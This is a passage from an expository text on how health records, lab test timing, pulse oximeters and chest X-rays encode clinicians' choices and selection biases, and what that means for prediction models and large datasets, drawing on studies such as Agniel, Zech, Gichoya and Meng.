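Agniel and colleagues measured how much information the ordering of tests carries. Their data covered 272 kinds of laboratory test and all 669,452 patients aged up to 89 whom two large Boston hospitals treated from July 2005 to July 2006. For each patient and each kind of test, they picked one test at random from that year and looked up the previous test of the same kind, if there was one. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records showed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

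Whether a test was ordered, regardless of its result, was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%), after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these and less likely to die for the other 22, which included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol.

The time of a white blood cell test provides information about a patient's prognosis beyond the result. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 pm whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). This is because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic accounted for some of the association between the hour and survival, but not all of it.

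The researchers then compared two kinds of model, both of which included age, sex and race. One added the test results and the laboratory's flags for high or low values. The other added the hour and weekday of the orders and the interval between the two tests. Of the 272 kinds of test, 210 had enough repeats for this comparison. Neither addition helped for 36 of these. Timing predicted survival better than results did for 118 of the other 174 (68%). The interval between tests was the best single variable for 76 of the 210, the result for 56 and the hour for 47.

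The results still mattered for most tests. The best model used both timing and results for 127 of the 210 tests, and results alone for 26, including testosterone. The models were also deliberately simple. Each covered one kind of test and included no information about the patient's diagnoses or drugs, so an order at 4 am could stand in for facts that a fuller model would have contained. Some substances in the blood also rise and fall over the day, so the hour may carry biological information. Still, the study shows that modellers misread the laboratory columns if they treat them only as measurements of the body.

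### When the hospital tests everyone

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients. Doctors order a lactate test for 200 of them, and 40 of those 200 (20%) die. Of the other 800, 8 (1%) die. A model whose only input is whether a doctor ordered the test has an AUC of 0.83, even though it uses no lactate results.

The hospital then starts testing everyone on arrival, so having a result no longer distinguishes one patient from another. If the patients and their treatment stay the same, 48 of the 1,000 will die, a risk of 4.8%. The model still assigns a 20% risk to every tested patient, so it predicts 200 deaths, and its AUC falls to 0.5.

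A model that also uses the results will do better, but it will still have the same problem. Suppose the results divide the patients as follows, where a "raised" lactate is above the normal range.

| | Patients | Deaths | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctors choose whom to test** | | | |
| Untested | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Normal lactate | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| Raised lactate | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| **The hospital tests everyone** | | | |
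| Normal lactate | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Raised lactate | 100 | 30 | 30% |

A normal lactate goes with a 10% risk of death under the old practice, because a doctor had been worried enough to check, but with a 2% risk under the new one, because most patients with a normal result were never a cause for concern. A model trained on data from the old period will predict 125 deaths instead of 48, and its AUC will fall from 0.86 to 0.78. The patients and the laboratory's machines have not changed, and every lactate value is correct.

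A common alternative is to assume that untested patients would have had normal results. In this example, the resulting model has an AUC of only 0.76 while doctors choose whom to test, but after the change in practice it predicts about 55 deaths, which is close to the true number. The modeller gives up some accuracy now for predictions that remain reliable when practice changes. The assumption works here only because I made nearly all the untested patients healthy, as they would be if doctors rarely missed anyone.

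### Gaps that differ between groups

Patients can go untested because they never reached a doctor, and this happens to some groups more than others. Zink and colleagues compared the conditions that participants reported having with those in their health records. For 29 of 37 conditions, the record was significantly more likely to lack the condition if the participant had delayed care or struggled to afford it. Among people who said they had hypertension, it was missing from the records of 47% of those who had delayed care or struggled to afford it and 41% of the others. This difference is small compared with the share missing in both groups, some of which may come from participants who misremembered a diagnosis or whose doctors worked at clinics that did not supply records to the programme.

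The researchers then trained a model to predict, from health records alone, who would receive a first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years. The AUC did not differ significantly between the groups. But at the chosen cut-off, the model identified 66.4% of the new cases among people with no trouble getting care, 58.2% among those who had trouble affording it and 57.0% among those who had delayed it. One likely reason is that a model that associates hypertension with diabetes will underestimate the risk of someone whose hypertension was never recorded. When the researchers added participants' self-reported conditions, the figure for people who had trouble affording care rose from 58.2% to 69.4%.

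The sample of 52,046 people had an incidence of 0.6%, or only about 310 new cases, so chance could easily move one group's figure by five points or more. The outcome came from the record, so a person with undiagnosed diabetes counted as healthy.

Even among people who reach a hospital, testing differs by race, but not always in the same direction. *Racial differences in laboratory testing* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) examined emergency visits at one hospital in Boston and one in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. Much of this difference disappeared among patients matched on age, sex, complaint and the triage nurse's urgency score. White patients were then more likely to have the test by 1.7 percentage points in Boston and 2.0 in Ann Arbor. Black patients were about two points more likely to have a troponin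 test, which detects damage to the heart. The study could not establish why these differences occurred.

*Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) found fairly small social differences in lactate testing among 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at the same Boston hospital. Black patients had slightly higher odds of a lactate test on the first day than White patients (an odds ratio of 1.19), and there was no clear difference for Asian or Hispanic patients. Over the whole stay, women had tests about 6% less often than men, and patients with planned admissions had them 70% more often than others. Social differences in testing may be smaller in intensive care because the staff there watch everyone closely.

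Clinicians also write differently about different groups of patients, which matters for models that use the text of notes as a predictor. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* reports that 71.0% of 54,936 hospital admission notes contained language casting doubt on the patient's account, and that notes about Black patients were significantly more likely to contain it than notes about White patients. Estimates of how common such language is depend heavily on what counts as doubt. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, a study of 13 million notes of many kinds, found terms that undermine a patient's credibility in only 0.82% of them. Differences in the notes may not start with the clinician. *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research* found that primary care notes about children's sleep problems varied with race and ethnicity,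 but could not determine whether clinicians wrote differently or families described the problems differently.

### What Delphi-2M learned

Models trained on whole health records can pick up such patterns without anyone adding a missing indicator. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which adapts the design of a language model to medical histories. It predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will come, much as a language model predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers trained it on the histories of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. It estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, and its average AUC for the next diagnosis is about 0.76.

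UK Biobank assembled these histories from participants' own reports, general practitioners, hospitals, and registries of cancers and deaths. Some sources were unavailable for some participants or periods. When someone's hospital records are missing, all the diagnoses that usually come from hospitals are missing together. Delphi-2M learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates that were on average ten times higher for people whose history already included another hospital record. Hospitals supply 93% of septicaemia (blood poisoning) diagnoses, and the model predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital data.

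Part of this difference makes medical sense, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some of the associations may reflect real paths from one diagnosis to another, but conclude that others appear to be artefacts of how UK Biobank assembled its data. The model may predict a low rate of septicaemia for a participant only because their hospital records never reached UK Biobank.

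The UK Biobank data also reflect how participants were recruited. Most joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and all had to be alive to do so, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. Mortality then jumps from zero when people join. The researchers warn that an analysis can wrongly attribute this jump to unrelated facts recorded at the same time.

Delphi-2M was also tested, without adjustment, on the records of 1.93 million people in Denmark. Its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 on later data from UK Biobank. Most of what the model had learned about ranking risks therefore carried over to a country that collects data differently, which would not have happened if the patterns had mainly reflected British record-keeping. However, an AUC doesn't show whether the predicted rates were right for Denmark, and a tenfold difference that comes partly from missing files could distort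 those rates.

### Why not use the information?

Researchers who study the traces of care largely support using them in prediction models, since they are real information and improve predictions. Agniel and colleagues argue that it is wrong to treat the effects of care processes as noise. An order at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience and examination of the patient, much of which the record doesn't otherwise contain. Sisk and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on methods for using informative presence and observation, and recommend that modellers consider these methods. They distinguish prediction from explanation. A researcher who wants to know whether high lactate causes death has to remove the influence of the doctor's decision to order the test, but a model that only has to predict death can benefit from it.

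Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using demographic details, facts available at admission and the items the hospital charged for on the first day. The data showed, for example, that a patient had had a troponin test, but not the result. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for published models that used full records, including results and notes. For predicting a long stay, the AUCs were 0.82 and 0.86. The comparison is rough because the published models came from only two hospitals, but it suggests that much of the predictive power of health records lies in what clinicians chose to do.

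A health record also registers clinicians' choices, such as which tests they order, and whether it helps a model to use them depends on the model's purpose. A hospital manager forecasting how many beds current patients will need next week can use these choices as a predictor, and it doesn't matter that the clinicians already know what they suspect. A doctor deciding how to treat one patient gains much less from a model that gives her back her own suspicion as a probability, and the model can even mislead her. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because she fears a dangerous condition and rules it out when the result is normal, while the model still predicts a high risk because she ordered the test.

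The prediction also depends on doctors continuing to order tests for the same reasons. Groenwold simulated what happens when they don't. He created 20,000 artificial patients with one predictor that doctors could measure and another that they could not record, and made the doctors more likely to measure the first in patients at higher risk. A model with an indicator for whether the measurement was missing had an AUC of 0.70 on new patients from the same system. It did better than a model that had the measurement for everyone, which had an AUC of 0.66, because the doctors' choices reflected the unrecorded predictor. When the doctors measured everyone instead, the model with the indicator overestimated risk by about 10 percentage points on average. When they measured a random half of the patients, its AUC fell to 0.54. A standard method of estimating the missing values had an AUC of 0.66 in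 that last case, but only 0.62 when practice stayed the same.

The model itself may change which measurements doctors order. If doctors use a printed score chart that gives points for a cholesterol measurement, they can see that the measurement matters and may start ordering it for more patients. Groenwold thinks this is less likely when the software works in the background and only flags high-risk patients, since doctors may then not know which facts it uses.

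Even where practice never changes, an indicator for a missing measurement can mislead for some patients. One man has no cholesterol measurement because his doctor examined him and saw no need for it. Another has none because he hasn't been able to afford a visit in five years. The model lowers the predicted risk equally for both, although only the first man's missing measurement reflects a doctor's judgment. Zink and colleagues tried to address this by adding a variable for whether a person had trouble getting care. The AUC didn't change, but the model identified slightly more of the new diabetes cases among people who had delayed care. Adding people's own reports of their conditions, which supply some of the missing facts, helped much more.

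A developer can measure how much a model depends on such traces by training it with and without them. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a similar check on a model that uses blood tests. The paper notes that doctors test patients more often as the disease gets worse, and it reports control analyses run to find out how much the pattern of testing contributed to the predictions. A hospital that plans to change its testing rules needs that figure before it adopts the model, because the change will remove that part of the model's accuracy.

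## Are scans and sensor readings exempt?

Scans and sensor readings also depend on human choices, because engineers have to turn a physical signal into a number and somebody has to decide whom to scan, with which machine and why. Mittelstadt and Floridi do not exempt them from the critique, since they count clinical imaging, wearable devices and home sensors as biomedical Big Data. A defender of health data could accept everything in the previous section but argue that it applies only to what people write, code or order. On this view, a note depends on the doctor, but a sensor or scanner responds to the patient's body, so its output is a raw fact. The argument has some force, because light and X-rays obey the same laws in every hospital.

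### How a pulse oximeter arrives at a number

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a fingertip, estimates oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Suppose the 80-year-old woman with pneumonia has a reading of 93% on arrival. The device infers this figure from light.

1. Two small lamps shine red and infrared light through the finger to a detector. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared light, and haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red.
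2. Each heartbeat pushes arterial blood into the finger, so the light that reaches the detector dips with the pulse. The device treats the pulsing part of the signal as arterial blood and the steady part as skin, bone and veins.
3. For each colour, it divides the pulsing part by the steady part. It then divides the red result by the infrared one to get a ratio, R.
4. It converts R to a percentage using a curve that the manufacturer fitted to volunteers, whose true saturation came from samples of arterial blood.

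A rough textbook version of the curve is saturation = 110 − 25 × R, so an R of 0.68 gives 93%.

Skin pigment should cancel out in the third step, because it dims the pulsing and steady parts of each colour in the same proportion, but in practice it doesn't cancel completely. One proposed reason is that the red lamp emits a band of wavelengths and pigment blocks some more than others, so the light that reaches the blood differs from the light the curve assumes. If this lowered the woman's R from 0.92 to 0.68, the device would show 93% when her saturation was 87%.

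In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues found errors of this size when they compared oximeter readings with arterial samples in two large groups of hospital patients. They looked for occult hypoxemia, a dangerously low saturation that the oximeter misses. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, reports their main finding, that arterial saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%. It warns that a hospital may send a patient with occult hypoxemia home.

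*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, traces the first report of this problem to 2005, when Bickler and colleagues found that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin. It also objects that Sjoding and colleagues, like most who followed them, pooled devices from several manufacturers, so their figures can't show which oximeter models are at fault. This is a good reason not to blame every oximeter, but it doesn't help a modeller whose dataset omits the make of the device.

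Later studies mostly agree on the direction of the error but differ on its size. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* compared 9,023 pairs of readings from 1,061 children, typically taken four minutes apart. Oximeters read too high by an average of 3.5 percentage points for White children and 4.3 for Black children. This 0.8-point gap was much smaller than the error the groups shared. Occult hypoxemia was still more common among Black children (9.6% against 5.8%), because a small shift moves many readings across a fixed threshold. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists nine studies that found more occult hypoxemia in Black patients and one that did not.

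*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found only suggestive evidence that patients fare worse because of the error, partly because the few available studies defined outcomes differently. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance that would ask manufacturers to test oximeters on more people with a wider range of skin tones.

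This error is harder for a clinical prediction model to handle than a cuff error that every patient shares, because it varies with the patient. Adjusting by race would not fully solve the problem, because hospital records usually contain a patient's race but not her skin colour, and people of the same recorded race differ widely in pigment. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans' hospitals, also found that readings for Black patients were less precise as well as more biased, so subtracting a few points would correct the average error but not reduce the scatter.

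Oximetry may not be the only vital sign that differs in this way. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from the values of vital signs alone.

### What an X-ray shows besides the chest

A patient who can stand usually has her chest X-ray taken in the radiology department, with her chest against the detector and the rays coming from behind. If a patient is too ill to leave her bed, a technician brings a portable machine and takes the picture from the front, which makes her heart look larger because it lies further from the detector. The image therefore shows how ill the staff thought she was, as a blood test at 4 am does.

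Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how much a model can learn from such marks. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to detect pneumonia. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

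A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861. This rule ranks most pairs correctly because, when one patient has pneumonia and another doesn't, the first usually came from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH.

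The network could identify the hospital from the image. A separate network trained to do this was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image without the token were also enough to identify the hospital.

To test whether networks exploit this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed.

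| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the network did at the hospitals that supplied the data and, broadly, the worse it did in Indiana. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that tracks the outcome only in the training data. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but Zech and colleagues changed only the pneumonia rates between the training sets, so the hospital is a much better explanation than chance. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes COVID-19 models that likewise learned to recognize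 the institution instead of the disease.

Their study doesn't settle why Mount Sinai had so much pneumonia. Most of its images were portable scans of patients too unstable to be moved, but the labels also contributed. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser definition than the other two used. The network may therefore have learned partly which hospital used the looser definition.

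The problem also occurs within a single hospital. A network identified without error whether Mount Sinai's portable scans came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and the hospital stored one department's images with black and white reversed.

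Some shortcuts would even pass a test at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled with the condition show the tube. A model that detects tubes will do well wherever doctors use them but miss new patients in the emergency department who still need one.

### Recovering race from an image

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. Their three main sets of chest X-rays came from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta (Emory University). The networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The AUCs were 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

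The researchers then looked for an explanation among the features that might differ between groups:

- Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the images reached at most 0.61.
- A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65.
- Removing the brightest parts of the image, which are mostly bone, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.96 in the Boston data.
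- Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital location still recognised race.
- Networks still did so after filtering had left nothing that the radiologists on the team could identify as an X-ray.

One of their controls gives more support to disease as an explanation. A network they trained on Boston images with diseases spread equally across the groups had an AUC of 0.75, far below the usual 0.94 to 0.97. Balancing a dataset often means discarding images, so a smaller training set might explain some of the drop.

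Other researchers have predicted race less well. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, did much worse, with an AUC that Gichoya and colleagues cite as 0.66 on X-rays from 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the way Jabbour's team reused a network trained on other hospitals' images hurt its performance. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* used ultrasound videos of the heart. Its networks predicted age and sex well at other institutions but race poorly, and its experiments suggest that the predictions relied on known differences between the groups. Ultrasound and X-rays record different things, so this result and Gichoya and colleagues' could both be right.

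Nobody has identified what the networks detect in chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, not a biological one, and their result doesn't contradict this. How people live affects their bodies, and a network can predict race using only some combination of features that differs on average between groups.

The ability to recognise race also does not prove that a diagnostic model uses it. Gichoya and colleagues did not measure differences in diagnostic accuracy themselves, and their warning of harm draws on earlier studies that had found them. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes the differences to the shared decision threshold, the single cut-off above which a model flags a patient of any group. If that is right, hospitals might reduce them by changing the cut-off, without removing the traces of race from the images, which Gichoya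 and colleagues think may be impossible. The 2026 study also had to use the race that the hospital recorded most often across each patient's admissions, because these records sometimes varied.

### Predicting insurance from a normal X-ray

In the United States, type of health insurance is a rough guide to income. Medicaid is public insurance for people on low incomes, Medicare is public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, and many others have private insurance through an employer. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could distinguish public from private insurance using a normal chest X-ray. They kept only frontal images from patients under 65 that were labelled "no finding" and showed no tubes or other devices. This left 36,255 images from the Boston hospital and 6,261 from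 Stanford.

The best of their three networks reached a modest AUC of 0.70 in Boston and 0.68 at Stanford, and the other two scored between 0.61 and 0.67. When the researchers assigned the insurance labels at random, the AUC fell to about 0.5, the level of chance, so the networks had found a real pattern. Blacking out any one of nine squares of the image made little difference, which suggests that the signal isn't confined to one area.

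Age is an obvious alternative explanation. Jabbour and colleagues had also predicted insurance from X-rays with an AUC of 0.70, but the patient's age alone gave the same result. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out everyone over 64, and their best model using only age, race and sex had an AUC of 0.59. But they had sorted patients into three age bands and three racial groups. If the model received these coarse categories, 0.59 may understate what exact age and race would predict, and an X-ray can reveal age quite precisely. Training the X-ray model on White patients alone left its AUC almost unchanged in Boston (0.695) and lowered it to 0.65 at Stanford, which is evidence against the model relying mainly on race.

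The networks may also have picked up the effects of chronic disease, which the label "no finding" doesn't rule out. Chen and colleagues merged Medicaid and Medicare into one "public" group, and people under 65 generally qualify for Medicare because of a long-term disability or kidney failure.

A third possibility is that the signal comes from hospital routines. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that scanners and patient positioning could differ with insurance, but they think much of the signal probably comes from the body, because the result was strongest in the Boston data, which came from one hospital. Evidence from Mount Sinai weakens this argument, since a network there could tell images from two departments apart every time. The Boston study also pooled X-rays taken from the front and from behind. If publicly insured patients more often have their X-rays in the emergency department, the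 network could learn to recognize the department.

In all three explanations, the X-ray depends to some degree on the patient's social circumstances, either through her body or through the route that brought her to the machine. The explanations would call for different remedies, though. A hospital can standardise its scanners, but a model that ignored the effects of poverty on the body might also ignore real disease. Chen and colleagues assume that insurance could affect predictions of disease, but they did not test this. An earlier paper, *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020), gives the assumption some support, since it found that networks reading chest X-rays missed disease most often in patients with Medicaid.

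### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

The same ability to find patterns that people overlook can correct a mistake in medicine. Doctors have long graded osteoarthritis of the knee, the wearing down of the joint, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago in White British populations. In American data, Black patients report more knee pain than White patients with the same grade, and many researchers inferred that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress.

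Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested this by training a network to predict patients' own reports of pain from X-rays, rather than the radiologists' standard grade. Pain was scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. They trained the network on X-rays of 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295. Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse than the others. The gap was 9.7 points among knees with the same standard grade and 6.1 points among knees with the same network score, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%.

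Gichoya's result gives reason to suspect that the network had simply recognised Black patients and predicted more pain for them. The researchers checked this in several ways. The network's score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and it did better than the standard grade within each group. They also trained a network on data that excluded Black patients, so it could not have learned to connect being Black with pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse sets. The result also held when they trained on data from four of the five recruitment sites and tested on the fifth.

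The score is still a weak guide to an individual's pain. It explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade. The researchers could not say which features of the knee it used, and they did not test whether patients would do better if surgeons used it. But the score could affect who gets an operation. If hospitals considered knees with severe pain and severe damage for surgery, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify under the standard grade and 22% under the network's score.

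*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of case "corrective discontinuity", a deliberate break with an older way of representing patients that brings the data closer to what patients experience. The case is a problem for the view that data only repeat the assumptions of the people who collect them, because the X-rays contained information that the grade left out, and researchers could find it by using patients' reports, the least objective-looking data in the study. It is also a problem for the view that data are an objective analogue of reality, because the same images supported one conclusion when researchers summarised them with the old scale and another when they used patients' pain reports.

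### What a reference can check

Instruments have an advantage over notes and codes because researchers can check their readings against a standard, such as arterial blood for an oximeter. There is no such standard for judging the decision to X-ray a patient in bed, or not to X-ray her at all. A hospital can record why staff ordered each scan, but it can't find out what the scans it didn't take would have shown.

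Choosing whom to measure also limits the evidence about an oximeter's accuracy. Hospital studies include only patients who had arterial blood drawn, so the 11.7% describes those patients and not everyone on the ward. Laboratory studies avoid this by sampling every volunteer, but volunteers are usually healthy. A blood sample from the woman with pneumonia would show within minutes that her saturation was 87%, but her doctor is less likely to order one because the oximeter shows 93%.

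## Does a larger dataset come closer to reality?

A larger dataset reduces errors that arise by chance, but not errors that come from who gets recorded or how they are measured. If the nurse took 500 blood pressure readings instead of five, the standard error would fall to about a tenth of its size, but a cuff that was too small would still make the average too high by the same amount.

In practice, even a small sampling bias is very hard to overcome with data that cover less than 99% of the population, according to *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University. The post also describes the intuition that estimates should become steadily more accurate as coverage approaches 99%, because a sample that large gives almost no error even if the sampling was somewhat biased. By this reasoning, a dataset that contains half the population seems halfway to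 one that contains everyone and so has no selection at all.

### A small correlation in a large population

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for the difference between the average in a dataset and the average in the population:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the number of people in the population, n is the number recorded, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's outcome and whether the dataset includes that person. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.

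The formula follows from the definition of an average. The recorded average minus the true one equals the covariance between the outcome and being recorded, divided by the recorded fraction, f = n/N. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of being recorded is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f gives √((1 − f)/f), or √((N − n)/n). The formula holds however people came to be recorded, as long as the recorded values are correct.

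Suppose that a region has 1,000,000 adults, 10% of whom have diabetes, and that its hospitals hold records on 250,000 of them. The standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 and the middle term is √3, or about 1.73. If the correlation is 0.05, the error is

0.05 × 1.73 × 0.3 ≈ 0.026

The records will therefore show a prevalence of 12.6%. A random sample of about 133 adults would typically be just as far off, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Here, a correlation of only 0.05 means that the hospitals have records on 31.5% of the adults with diabetes and 24.3% of the others. An analyst who applies the usual formula for a random sample to the 250,000 records will get a margin of error of only 0.13 points and will confidently report a prevalence between 12.5% and 12.7%. Meng warns that a larger dataset can make analysts surer of a wrong answer.

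If the correlation stays at 0.05, adding records from the same region helps slowly.

| Adults recorded, out of 1,000,000 | Error in percentage points | Random sample with a similar error |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 2.6 | 133 |
| 500,000 | 1.5 | 400 |
| 800,000 | 0.75 | 1,600 |
| 900,000 | 0.5 | 3,600 |

Pooling data from ten such regions gives records for 2.5 million of 10 million adults, so the recorded fraction and the error stay the same.

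Nobody can calculate the correlation from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has been recorded. Meng estimated it for the 2016 US presidential election, where the result showed how far off the polls had been. In a large election survey, the correlation between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With that correlation, a survey of 2.3 million voters, 1% of those eligible, is about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

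A larger dataset can still be more accurate than a small survey. Meng compared a 1% survey with a 60% response rate to an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. The administrative data are more accurate unless the correlation between being included in the data and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as large as in the survey. If they cover only 50% of the population, the limit falls to about 13 times.

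### Three surveys of vaccination

Researchers can rarely calculate the correlation, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three online surveys of American adults.

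| Survey | Responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

In April, the Delphi–Facebook estimate was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been. The smallest survey was much more accurate, and its margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

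Delphi–Facebook (which has no connection with the Delphi-2M model) recruited people through Facebook. Even after weighting, only 21% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults, and people with that level of education were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census Bureau adjusted its survey for education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high, so the people who answered must also have differed in some other way. Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. Its small size does not explain its accuracy, because two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined missed the CDC's figure.

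In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, who designed the Delphi–Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the paper. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said that they had built it to detect local changes and compare places. In late March it ranked the states by vaccination rate as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have, and that was close to its worst week. This is a fair reply, since a survey can rank states well while getting every state's level wrong, much as a model can have good discrimination but poor calibration. But tracking change requires a roughly constant bias, and this one grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign.

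### Who joined UK Biobank

Medical research that depends on volunteers has the same problem. UK Biobank, which supplied the training data for Delphi-2M, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared the volunteers with census data on the people UK Biobank could have invited. Only 4.4% of the volunteers reported poor health, compared with 9.3% in the census, although the volunteers were about 3.5 years older on average. About 90% of them owned their homes, compared with 74% in the census. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* found that older, more educated and non-smoking people were especially likely to join.

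Such a dataset understates how common illness is, but many researchers think it can still show how one thing relates to another. Cox, Kartsonaki and Keogh (2018), in *Big data*, hold that representativeness matters less for relative measures such as risk ratios, though they warn of bias if unmeasured factors affect both who takes part and what the researchers are studying. Van Alten and colleagues compared 21 associations in UK Biobank with the census and found that all of them differed, with two having the wrong sign. In the census, people born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health, but in UK Biobank they were about half a point less likely, probably because poor health kept more of the older people from taking part.

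### What carries over to prediction

Meng's formula concerns averages, and he left predictions about individuals to a later paper. A clinical prediction model can correctly estimate the risk for people with particular predictor values even if the average in its training data is wrong. Whether it does depends on why people are missing from the data.

Let Y be 1 for people who have the outcome and 0 for the others, let X stand for the predictors, and let R be 1 for people in the dataset. Bayes' rule gives

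P(Y=1 | X, R=1) = P(R=1 | Y=1, X) × P(Y=1 | X) / P(R=1 | X)

P(Y=0 | X, R=1) = P(R=1 | Y=0, X) × P(Y=0 | X) / P(R=1 | X)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one and taking logarithms gives

log-odds in the dataset = log-odds in the population + log(r₁/r₀)

where r₁ is the recording rate among people with predictors X who have the outcome, and r₀ is the rate among those with the same predictors who don't.

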